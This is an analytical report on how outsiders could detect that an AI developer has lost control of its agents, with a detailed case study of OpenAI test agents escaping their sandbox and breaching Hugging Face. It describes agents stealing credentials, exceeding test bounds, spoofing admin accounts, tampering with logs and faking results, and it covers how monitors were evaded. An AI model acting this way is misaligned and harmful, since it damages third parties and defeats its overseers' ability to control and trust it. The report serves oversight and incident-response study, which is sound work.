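# Detecting from outside that an AI developer has lost control of its systems

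## What has to be detected, and who is in a position to see it

A developer has lost control of an AI system when the system acts outside what the developer intends or permits and the developer cannot promptly stop or correct it. The developer, meaning the company that trains and runs the system, is normally also the first source of information about any failure. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators. That arrangement works only if the developer notices the problem, reports it honestly and has accurate records. An outside observer, meaning anyone who does not depend on the developer's management for information, cannot assume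 any of this.

### What counts as loss of control

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents can do a lot of damage without anyone losing control of them. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was given a routine bug to fix. It deleted and rebuilt the whole production environment as the most efficient solution, causing a 13-hour outage. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how public information might reveal uncontrolled AI, treats the outage as an example of how loss of control could begin. By the definition above, it was an ordinary malfunction unless engineers tried and failed to stop the agent.

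Misuse by customers is a separate problem from loss of control. If a criminal directs a model to break into a bank, the criminal is the attacker and the model is a tool, so Bollinger and colleagues leave such cases out of their study. The bank would find it hard to tell the two problems apart, since it may see the same stolen passwords and machine-speed activity whether or not a person is directing the model.

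People can also lose control gradually, by relying on AI for so many decisions that human control wears away. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this "passive" loss of control in the second *International AI Safety Report*. Gradual dependence leaves no incident for an observer to find, but it makes incidents easier to miss. Bollinger and colleagues found that once agents prove useful, their operators review the output less critically and lose track of what the agents have done.

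Authors disagree about how bad things must get before the term applies. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for AI systems outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Somani and colleagues require that human oversight fail to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI adequately, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. In Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), an AI safety organisation reviewed 130 works, found the existing definitions too varied to reconcile, and sorted twelve scenarios by their severity and by how hard the harm would be to interrupt. It arrived at three degrees:

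- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage that people can still contain, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: permanent and maximally severe, meaning human extinction.

A lower threshold than the one Bengio and colleagues use makes more sense for detection, because an observer who waits until recovery is impossible can do nothing with the discovery. But a low threshold also covers incidents that vary widely in severity. Apollo Research warns that conflating them leads to overreaction to minor failures and poor preparation for serious ones, so an observer has to judge severity separately from whether control was lost.

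### Models that outsiders do not know about

A developer's most capable model is often one the public doesn't know about. Staff can use a new model on the company's own code and research while colleagues are still preparing its safeguards and launch. Using a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release, is called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the practice, predicted that the most advanced systems would run first inside the companies developing them, and found that governance of this stage appeared to be absent. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, objects in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that developers who build models in secret, and announce them only on release, put the public at risk without its knowledge or consent.

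Developers have since begun to treat internal use as a stage with its own risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review before internal deployment. It also argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those whose behaviour conflicts with their developer's intentions) is more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use.

Outsiders sometimes learn of a model early, but a regulator cannot plan on such luck. In March 2026, Anthropic inadvertently left files in an unsecured data cache. Bollinger and colleagues recount that this leak made public the existence of Claude Mythos Preview, its capabilities and the company's internal risk assessment weeks before any announcement.

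One possible failure at this stage is a rogue deployment, which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the real issues, but METR's definition does not require the agents to be malicious. A developer can also lose control without a rogue deployment, because agents in a run that staff approved can go well beyond their instructions.

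METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the fullest public attempt to judge how likely such a deployment was. With the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR assessed whether the agents at work inside those companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one alive against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The report also found that on hard tasks agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious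 actions to gain long-term power.

Much of the reassurance in METR's finding depends on there being an "active investigation". The finding gives no such assurance about a deployment that nobody is looking for. A company investigates when it has some reason to, and an outsider's report may provide that reason.

The assessment is also becoming outdated. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and in November its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was still fast and becoming harder to measure. The March assessment is therefore better read as a minimum. Nobody can confidently set a maximum, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should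 be transparent*).

A real case came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an observer who followed only public launches would not have known about it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause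 investigations*.

### What the developer knows, and whether its word is good

The traces that reach an outsider depend heavily on the developer's own state of knowledge.

In an invented case of concealment, a company's engineers discover several hundred agents running on chips that the accounts still list under a cancelled project. Shutting them all down takes nine days. Management postpones a product launch "for quality reasons", hires a forensic firm under a strict confidentiality agreement and tells the regulator nothing. The evidence lies mostly in what people do. Engineers and lawyers know what happened, a launch date has moved, and somebody has paid an unusual invoice. A real episode is similar but proves less. OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and Moody writes that the company seems to have known for many months without disclosing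 it. Such silence may be a cover-up, or may only mean that nobody thought the matter worth announcing.

A developer that does not know it has lost control behaves differently. Suppose an agent assigned to speed up software tests finds a university's cloud password in a public code repository and uses it to rent servers. The university gets a bill for $40,000. When its administrators ask the developer about it, a spokesperson sincerely replies that the company is aware of no problem. Employees can't leak what they don't know, and they go about their work as usual. Other people hold all the useful evidence, which consists of the bill, the login records and the network traffic. What happened in July 2026 was largely a case of this kind, although OpenAI had already seen some early signals which, it later wrote, "could have triggered an earlier response". A company can hold several pieces of the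 evidence before anyone there connects them.

The developer's logs, messages or spokespeople may also have become unreliable. In a third invented example, agents can now edit the company's activity logs and send mail from a few staff accounts. A regulator requests a month of logs. The head of security supplies them in good faith, but the relevant entries are missing, and an agent uses a staff account to send a follow-up email confirming that the logs are complete. Here the observer has to look for contradictions between the company's records and outside records, such as a cloud provider's invoices or electricity meter readings, and may need to question people face to face.

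That full scenario is hypothetical, but parts of it have occurred. Erasing evidence is one of the deceptive behaviours METR tracks in agents. On the German wiki, agents created an account whose name looked like an administrator's but had a Cyrillic letter in place of the nearly identical Latin one. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined after the July attack were spoofed. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic, in the role of a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the planning notes, and METR concluded that doing the same would be very hard for the models of that time.

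These conditions can follow one another. A company that doesn't know it has lost control may find out and start hiding it within days, and an observer who sticks to the earlier explanation will then look for evidence in the wrong place.

### Who can see what

No outside observer sees the whole of such an event. The delays in the table are rough estimates based on each observer's usual sources of information, and the actual delay could be much longer.

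| Observer | What they can see | How soon | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims of an attack | Intrusions, misused passwords, altered or copied files, the network addresses involved | Hours to months, depending on their own monitoring | Who or what is behind the addresses, and whether a person gave the orders |
| Cloud and network providers | Rented machines, traffic volumes and destinations, calls to AI services, odd bills | Minutes to days, if somebody is looking | The purpose of the work, encrypted content, activity confined to the developer's own hardware |
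| Electricity suppliers | A site's power use, with sudden rises and falls | Minutes to hours where meters report continuously | What the chips are computing; a small deployment disappears in normal variation |
| Investors and auditors | Spending, contracts, legal reserves, unexplained invoices | A quarter to a year | Technical events, and sums too small to matter in the accounts |
| Former staff | Incidents, warnings and decisions up to the day they left | Days to years, depending on when they speak | Later events, other teams' work, anything that nobody inside noticed |
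| Journalists | Leaks, court papers, public traces, accounts from several insiders | Days to months | Internal systems, and documents that no source will hand over |
| Regulators | Mandatory reports, and any documents or testimony they have the power to compel | Days to months after an event or a request | Matters outside their mandate, and facts unknown to the developer |
| Intelligence agencies | Intercepted communications, foreign networks, human sources | Close to real time for targets they already watch | Companies they have no authority to watch; secrecy may also stop them sharing what they learn |

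Cloud providers look like the best placed of these. The practitioners whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed had most confidence in monitoring traffic to inference providers, the services that run AI models on request, because the most advanced models run through a small number of cloud companies. But according to the same study, the companies that can see this traffic are not the ones watching for AI safety risks. Cloud providers also see less as agents move from rented cloud machines to local hardware, and for the same reason they may see little of a developer that runs its internal models in its own data centres. Bollinger and colleagues think public sources are worth monitoring, but conclude that these sources alone cannot reveal loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because much of the most informative data, such as logs of a model's activity, is private.

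An observer's usefulness also depends on what the developer knows. Former staff may be the best source on a cover-up but know nothing about an event that nobody at the company noticed. An electricity supplier's meter readings are a crude measure, but agents that can rewrite the company's logs can't necessarily alter them. A regulator's power to demand documents is useful against a company that hides them, but much less useful when the documents are false and the company doesn't know it.

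In the United States, even the formal power to investigate is in doubt. After the July attack, two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion.

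## How hidden failures in other organisations came to light

Few cases of AI developers losing control are public, so most of the evidence on how such a failure would surface comes from other fields. Computer network break-ins resemble cases where a developer doesn't know what is happening on its own machines, while fraud is closer to cases where someone inside is hiding the facts. Investigators in both fields have kept counts for years of who first noticed the problem.

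### Who notices first

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates computer break-ins for the organisations that suffer them. In the 2025 investigations covered by its report *M-Trends 2026* (2026), 52% of victims found the first evidence themselves, 34% were told by an outside body such as the police, a security company or a business partner, and 14% were told by the attackers, usually in a ransom note. The share of victims told by outsiders, including attackers, was 94% in 2011, 38% in 2017 and 57% in 2024.

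In Mandiant's figures, the median dwell time, the time between the start of an intrusion and its discovery, was 14 days. It was 9 days when victims made the discovery and 25 when an outside body did. Outside bodies tend to get the cases that the victim's own monitoring has already missed, so the gap doesn't show that they are slow. The median was 122 days when the intruders were spies who wanted to stay. An AI agent that broke into a company to finish a task would have no obvious reason to send a ransom note, so one of the quickest routes to discovery (a median of 7 days) would probably be missing. The figures also cover only how victims find out, not how an organisation learns that its own machines are attacking someone else.

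The largest regular count of frauds comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) analyses 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, all of them frauds by people against the organisation they worked for. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, almost three times as many as internal audit, the next most common source. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, while customers, vendors and other outsiders supplied 34%, so outsiders' tips led to roughly one discovery in seven. The typical fraud lasted 12 months. Frauds found through surveillance and monitoring had lasted a median of 6 months, compared with 24 months for those the organisation learned about from the police.

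The employer in these cases was the victim and normally wanted to know what had happened, but the media learned of only 1% of the cases. Employers referred 54% to law enforcement, and some of those that did not cited fear of bad publicity. An organisation can therefore learn of a serious internal failure and deal with it without the public finding out, even when the organisation has done nothing wrong.

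Exposure depends more on other people when management is doing the misleading. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, including those at Enron and WorldCom. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who started the exposure, which was sometimes not the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually given that title.

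The companies themselves exposed about 30% of the frauds, mostly after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Of the other 152 cases, employees exposed 17%, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5%, journalists 13%, industry regulators 13% and auditors about 10%. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US agency formally responsible for policing such frauds, exposed 7%. Weighting cases by the size of fines and settlements raises the journalists' share to 24%. Wirecard, a German payments company, fits the same pattern. Journalists and short sellers doubted it for years before its auditor refused to approve its accounts.

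Dyck and colleagues explain this partly by what people learn in their ordinary work. An industry regulator may come across a fraud while using its powers for purposes unrelated to finance, whereas a securities regulator has to look for it. Cloud providers and electricity suppliers have a similar advantage with AI developers, since they already collect data for billing.

Financial incentives also made a difference. In healthcare, where informants can often claim a share of whatever the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged being fired, leaving under duress or losing significant responsibilities. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the legal protection Congress added in 2002 had helped.

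### How much nobody finds

All these percentages describe failures that somebody found. Dyck and colleagues note that their sample lacks both the frauds that nobody caught and those that companies caught so early that the public never heard of them. Mandiant's median dwell time has the same problem. It leaves out intrusions that began in 2025 and are still running, which makes it too short, and intrusions that victims stopped within an hour without calling anybody in, which makes it too long, so the direction of the overall error is uncertain. Selection may also partly explain why tips dominate, because a fraud that no colleague or customer is in a position to notice produces no tip and may never be counted.

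To estimate how many failures stay hidden, researchers need an event that suddenly exposes more of them. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. After November 2001, its former clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look closely, and journalists and short sellers searched the same companies for the next scandal. The study counted only frauds that had begun before then, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.

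The estimate follows from a short piece of probability. In any group of companies, the rate of exposed fraud equals the rate of fraud multiplied by the chance of catching it. If Andersen's clients committed fraud as often as everyone else, the rate of fraud cancels when one group is divided by the other. If the extra scrutiny also caught every fraud among Andersen's former clients, what remains is the normal chance of detection:

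chance of detection = exposed-fraud rate at other companies ÷ exposed-fraud rate at former Andersen clients

In a hypothetical case where investigators exposed fraud at 1% of other companies and 3% of former Andersen clients, the normal chance of detection would be one third. The best estimate from the real data was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. Different definitions of fraud produced estimates between 0.29 and 0.52.

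Both assumptions are open to challenge. If Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest, the method would exaggerate the amount of hidden fraud, but Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that they were. The assumption that scrutiny caught every fraud is surely too strong, but that error would make the method understate hidden fraud. The true detection rate is below one third if scrutiny missed any fraud, or if a general rise in vigilance after Enron helped to expose frauds at the other companies. The study covers alleged fraud because nearly all such cases settle before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive.

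Applying the one-third figure to AI developers would be guesswork, because large listed companies publish audited accounts and attract short sellers, while no comparable group is paid to find out whether a company's AI agents are under control. The 44 incidents that METR has documented are only the ones people noticed.

The four cases that follow are also a biased sample. Each became famous because the truth eventually came out, and equally serious failures that stayed hidden could not be included.

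### Chernobyl, 1986

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On 28 April, monitors that check staff for contamination at the gates of Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant sounded an alarm. According to its report *Chernobyl* (1986), the Swedish radiation protection institute (SSI) heard of the alarm at around 10 a.m. that day. Its emergency task force convened half an hour later.

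When fallout from Chernobyl reached Sweden, the Swedes first suspected their own facilities. The Forsmark nuclear plant sent about 800 people away from the site, according to the Kyiv Post. Lars Wahlström, the plant's radiology supervisor, telephoned the nuclear research company at Studsvik and found its managers in a crisis meeting, convinced that the leak came from one of their own laboratories. According to his account, published by the Dutch nuclear energy archive Laka, he came to doubt that anything was wrong with Forsmark's reactors as news of similar readings arrived from Finland. In Uppsala, staff of the Geological Survey of Sweden (SGU) carried a spectrometer onto their office roof. According to SGU's *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*, they measured a raised level of radiation that was not natural and reported it that afternoon. Weather data then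 showed that the wind had come from the east.

Soviet officials at first told Swedish diplomats in Moscow that they knew of no accident. That evening, not quite three days after the explosion, the official news agency TASS acknowledged the accident. Christensen (1986), in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*, called the statement unprecedented. Readings from foreign instruments had made denial pointless, but Christensen reported that it was impossible to assess the number of casualties independently.

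### Sverdlovsk, 1979

Seven years earlier, the Soviet government had hidden an accident for much longer. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped into the air from a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died over the following weeks. No foreign instrument detected the release. By the end of the year, a Russian émigré magazine in West Germany had printed rumours of an outbreak, and in March 1980 the United States asked for an explanation.

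Soviet officials blamed the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat. People can catch anthrax that way, and the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so nobody abroad could disprove the story. When Soviet doctors presented it to American scientists in 1988, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found it plausible. President Boris Yeltsin blamed the military in 1992 but offered no evidence.

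Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from their autopsies, and in 1993 they and their co-authors showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Meselson, meanwhile, had taken a team to the city. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, appeared in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues used an official list of the dead and interviews with relatives and survivors to work out where the victims had been during the day on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from the military compound. Livestock had died in villages further along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away, and weather records showed that the wind that day blew from the north. Sales of contaminated meat would not have caused deaths along the path of the wind.

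### Volkswagen, 2014–2015

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. The laboratory results were genuine measurements, but they did not reflect what the cars emitted in normal driving.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned road tests of American diesels, expecting them to prove clean and set an example for Europe. Engineers at West Virginia University drove three cars on ordinary roads with portable analysers on board. Thompson, Carder, Besch and colleagues (2014) found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). Both Volkswagens passed in the laboratory.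 The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which made it hard to blame the equipment or diesel engines in general.

Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults and unusual driving conditions had caused the high emissions in the road tests, and it recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars in 2015 and found that they still exceeded the limits. It and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until Volkswagen explained the discrepancy. In August a Volkswagen employee told the California regulator about the software used to cheat emissions tests, against his supervisors' instructions, according to the statement of facts in the company's 2017 plea agreement. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating in September, sixteen months after the road tests became public and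 about seven years after the first cars went on sale. About 11 million vehicles worldwide contained the software.

### SolarWinds, 2020

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells software called Orion that other organisations use to manage their networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, got into its systems in 2019 and added a hidden entrance to Orion's updates. From March 2020, about 18,000 customers received the altered software, which carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature. The intruders then exploited the hidden entrance at around 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

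One of the customers was FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant. In November 2020 its staff noticed a second phone registered to receive login codes for an employee's account, and the employee said it was not his. They traced the intrusion to their Orion server, reverse-engineered the software and found the hidden code. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day, almost nine months after the first altered updates went out.

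Zetter (2023), in *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*, reports that the US Department of Justice noticed strange traffic from an Orion server in May 2020 and raised it with SolarWinds, whose engineers looked for a flaw and could not find one. The company was not covering anything up, but its mistaken answer delayed the investigators by six months.

### What carries over to AI

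In all of these cases the harm spread beyond the organisation, but how far it spread strongly affected how the failure came to light. Fallout from Chernobyl reached another country's instruments, and the Soviet government admitted the accident within three days. The anthrax released at Sverdlovsk stayed inside the Soviet Union, where the same government controlled the hospitals and the files. When AI agents attack another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, they leave evidence with a victim that has strong reason to examine it. A rogue deployment confined to the developer's own data centre would be closer to Sverdlovsk, since the developer would hold most of the evidence.

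Independent measurements proved more reliable than official statements, whether those were lies, honest mistakes or, in Yeltsin's case, a true admission without proof. Inspectors of nuclear material take their own samples for the same reason. But measurements alone were not always enough. Volkswagen explained away the West Virginia results for more than a year after they became public, and confessed only when regulators were holding up its sales for the following year. The first sign of a failure often came from equipment or checks that served another purpose. Forsmark's monitors were there to protect its staff, and they were useful because people at the plant knew the normal readings and could recognise a change. An observer of AI developers will need similar records from before an incident.

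When an organisation was concealing something, insiders knew about it first. Volkswagen's engineers had worked on the software that cheated emissions tests for years before anyone put an emissions analyser in one of the cars. At SolarWinds, nobody on the staff knew about the breach, so protecting or rewarding informants would not have exposed it any earlier.

Victims tend to misread the first signal. Two Swedish nuclear sites each thought they had a leak, and Swedish experts corrected the error within hours by comparing readings from several places. The victim of an AI agent may similarly suspect ordinary criminals, but companies often keep the details of break-ins to themselves, which makes the same comparison much harder.

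Physical evidence also lasts longer than digital evidence. Nobody could take back the fallout over Sweden, and the Sverdlovsk pathologists' samples could still be analysed more than a decade later. Computer logs are usually deleted on a schedule. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (Mandiant, 2026, executive edition) notes that many organisations keep logs for 90 days, while intrusions involving one especially stealthy program lasted 393 days on average. By the time those victims looked, the record of how the intruder got in was usually gone. Some intruders also erase logs deliberately, as AI agents have done.

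A further difference is that software is easy to copy. A reactor or a military laboratory stays in one place, so wind records can lead investigators back to it. If agents can copy themselves or start new instances on rented machines, tracing an attack leads to a machine where one copy ran, and shutting it down may not end the incident. But copying sometimes helps investigators. Tests of two Volkswagens were enough to raise the alarm about 11 million cars because all of them contained the same kind of software. Testing one copy of an AI model can likewise reveal something about the others, unless the model behaves better under test, as the cars did.

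Speed may be the hardest difference to plan for. The Swedish authorities had a day to work out what had happened, and the cloud would not change its behaviour in the meantime. Mandiant found that the median time between one criminal group breaking into a network and handing access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Those attackers were people using automated tools. If AI agents work at that pace, an outsider who starts collecting evidence after the first alarm will miss most of what happened, so the recording has to be running already.

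## Tracing an attack to its source: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking ability. The test, ExploitGym, comes from academic researchers led by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, and requires a model to exploit flaws in real software. The agents escaped their sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate a program from other systems and the internet, and entered Hugging Face's systems in search of the test's solutions. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have to measure the models' full ability.

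For about a week, Hugging Face knew of an attack but not who was behind it, while OpenAI was running the agents responsible and didn't know they had attacked anyone. The table below compares what each company knew. The OpenAI column is based on the company's technical report of 26 August, and the Hugging Face column mainly on its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
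|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Apparently nothing, although agents were using exposed user credentials to set up a relay on its platform | Around this date, one team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Nothing | A monitoring tool reported a scan of the internal network; staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
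| 5 July | Nothing | Responders investigating an outage found that agents had taken over an internal server; they rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Its security tools picked up signs of an intruder over the weekend; staff cut off network access on Monday 13 July | Nothing about the attack |
| 16 July | It announced that AI agents had broken in, that it didn't know which model they used, and that it had told law enforcement | Only what Hugging Face had announced |
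| 17 July | OpenAI, a customer, was asking about the breach | It asked whether the breach had affected its own data |
| 19 July | Still not whose model it was | An alert at 12:03 UTC showed unusual account activity on its own network; staff saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI held credentials stolen in the attack | Its agents were probably the attackers |
| 21 July | The source was public | It announced that its models were responsible |

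The date of the customer enquiry is in dispute. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, puts it on 16 July.

The delays follow from the times that the two companies published:

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first reach the internet through an internal server, 26 May | OpenAI names its models publicly, 21 July | 56 days |
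| Network scan alert, 27 June | Alert that led to the discovery, 19 July | 22 days |
| Investigation of the outage, 5 July | Alert that led to the discovery, 19 July | 14 days |
| Agents first extract secrets from Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 UTC | Last recovered action, 13 July, 14:14 UTC | 2 days 10 hours |
| Agents first extract secrets from Hugging Face | OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 UTC | 8 days 7 hours |
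| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face make the link, 20 July | 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | OpenAI starts stopping the tests, 17:37 UTC | 5 hours 34 minutes |

Hugging Face discovered and ended the intrusion in under two and a half days. The median in Mandiant's investigations was nine days, even for victims who found the evidence themselves. OpenAI took more than three times as long as Hugging Face to notice anything after its agents got in, and the alert that started its investigation was about something else.

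### Three early signals at OpenAI

The first signal came in May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. One note asked whether any other agent had a missing file. By 26 May, agents were also using the server to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of activity at around that time, but OpenAI found that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the agents' message board existed or understand why it mattered.

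On 27 June, a security tool detected agents checking which machines on the internet would respond. Responders connected this to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package server both to leave each other messages and to get into the rest of the network. The staff on call still advised that there was no need to stop the test. ExploitGym measures hacking, so signs of hacking probably looked like the test working as planned. To recognize that the agents had gone beyond the test, responders would have needed a clear rule about which machines the agents were allowed to contact.

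The agents then used the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. This time responders investigated further and found an unauthorised user account and evidence of an administrator-level break-in. They took the server offline, removed the shared password that agents had exploited, and reported the software flaw to JFrog, the package server's maker. They treated the event as a security hole to close, and the hacking tests restarted on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again by a different route.

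In a companion article published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, which is stronger than the technical report's "could have". The first announcement, on 21 July, included neither admission. The public learned about the outage in early August, when Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) covered the Black Hat talk, and got the full sequence three weeks later. An outsider who relied on the July announcement would have thought the trouble began that month.

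Very little of this was visible from outside at the time. JFrog received a bug report on 6 July, but such a report need not mention that AI agents have already used the flaw to take over a server. Hugging Face had a clearer sign on its own platform, where agents had used credentials accidentally exposed by users to create a repository and run a small relay program on 26 May. Because the credentials were genuine, the activity would have appeared to come from those users. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July attack, but it was an example of the same behaviour seven weeks earlier.

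OpenAI argues that it would now catch a similar attack sooner. It had been using software to monitor the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in the tests that led to the attack. According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had already tuned its monitors to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, so the result is little evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one. OpenAI would also have had to respond to the alert better than it did to the one on 27 June. It now expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

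### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real threats from everyday noise in its security data. It says it detected the compromise by correlating several signals, not from any single alarm. The early probing was especially easy to overlook because each attempt fell below the level at which staff would escalate it, according to the security training organisation SANS.

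The alert was still slow to reach anyone who could act on it. According to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, the system recognised the attack but did not raise the alert's priority or page the team on call, which he calls "an escalation bug, not a blind spot". *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the Italian technology firm noze, gives a less favourable reading, in which the failure to raise the priority meant that nobody put the signals together while the attack was under way. Hugging Face's own description of how the signals were correlated fits Hatagale's account better. The delay came at a bad time, because the agents did most of their work inside the company over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day.

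Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs about 17,600 actions that the intruding agents took between 9 and 13 July and sorts them into about 6,280 groups. The count starts two days before the agents got into Hugging Face because it includes their preparations on a machine elsewhere. According to noze, 7,677 of the actions took place on 11 July. Most of the actions failed or led nowhere, and Hatagale counts only 56 that moved data out.

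This reconstruction depended partly on luck. The agents had taken over an outside machine and were directing the attack from it. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that machine while stopping the intrusion, then compared them with its own records, according to the passage of the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). A victim that only blocked the machine's address would not have recovered those logs.

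The logs were also hard to read. According to SANS, they contained long passages of the agents' reasoning and test code that looked like malicious software. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own hardware. This finished in hours what would normally take days. The agents had scrambled much of the stolen material, and a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face eventually recovered. A smaller organisation with the same alerts might have found the intrusion without learning its extent.

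Despite all this detail, Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. On 16 July it wrote that the agents seemed to use a framework for security research, which was a good clue. It suggested that somebody might have tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safeguards or used an open model without any. It did not mention that a developer might have lost track of its own agents during a test. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the news on 20 July as a step from AI-assisted to AI-led hacking. Readers had no particular reason to connect the story with an accident at an AI company.

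### How the two investigations met

OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned attacks on its own internal systems, which agents had resumed after the break-in at Hugging Face. Its security tool had detected unusual requests from accounts connected to the package server. In the five and a half hours before staff began stopping the tests, agents gained control of an underlying machine and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for that security tool's sensors. OpenAI says the agents' attempts to tamper with records of their actions did not affect the logs its monitors used, but the sensor credentials brought the agents close to a part of the system that investigators relied on.

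While tracing the agents' actions, OpenAI's staff found that the agents had been storing files in a user's account on an outside platform, which the technical report calls Organization 1. The files included credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have them cancelled, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. According to Willison, OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the attack while trying to warn Hugging Face.

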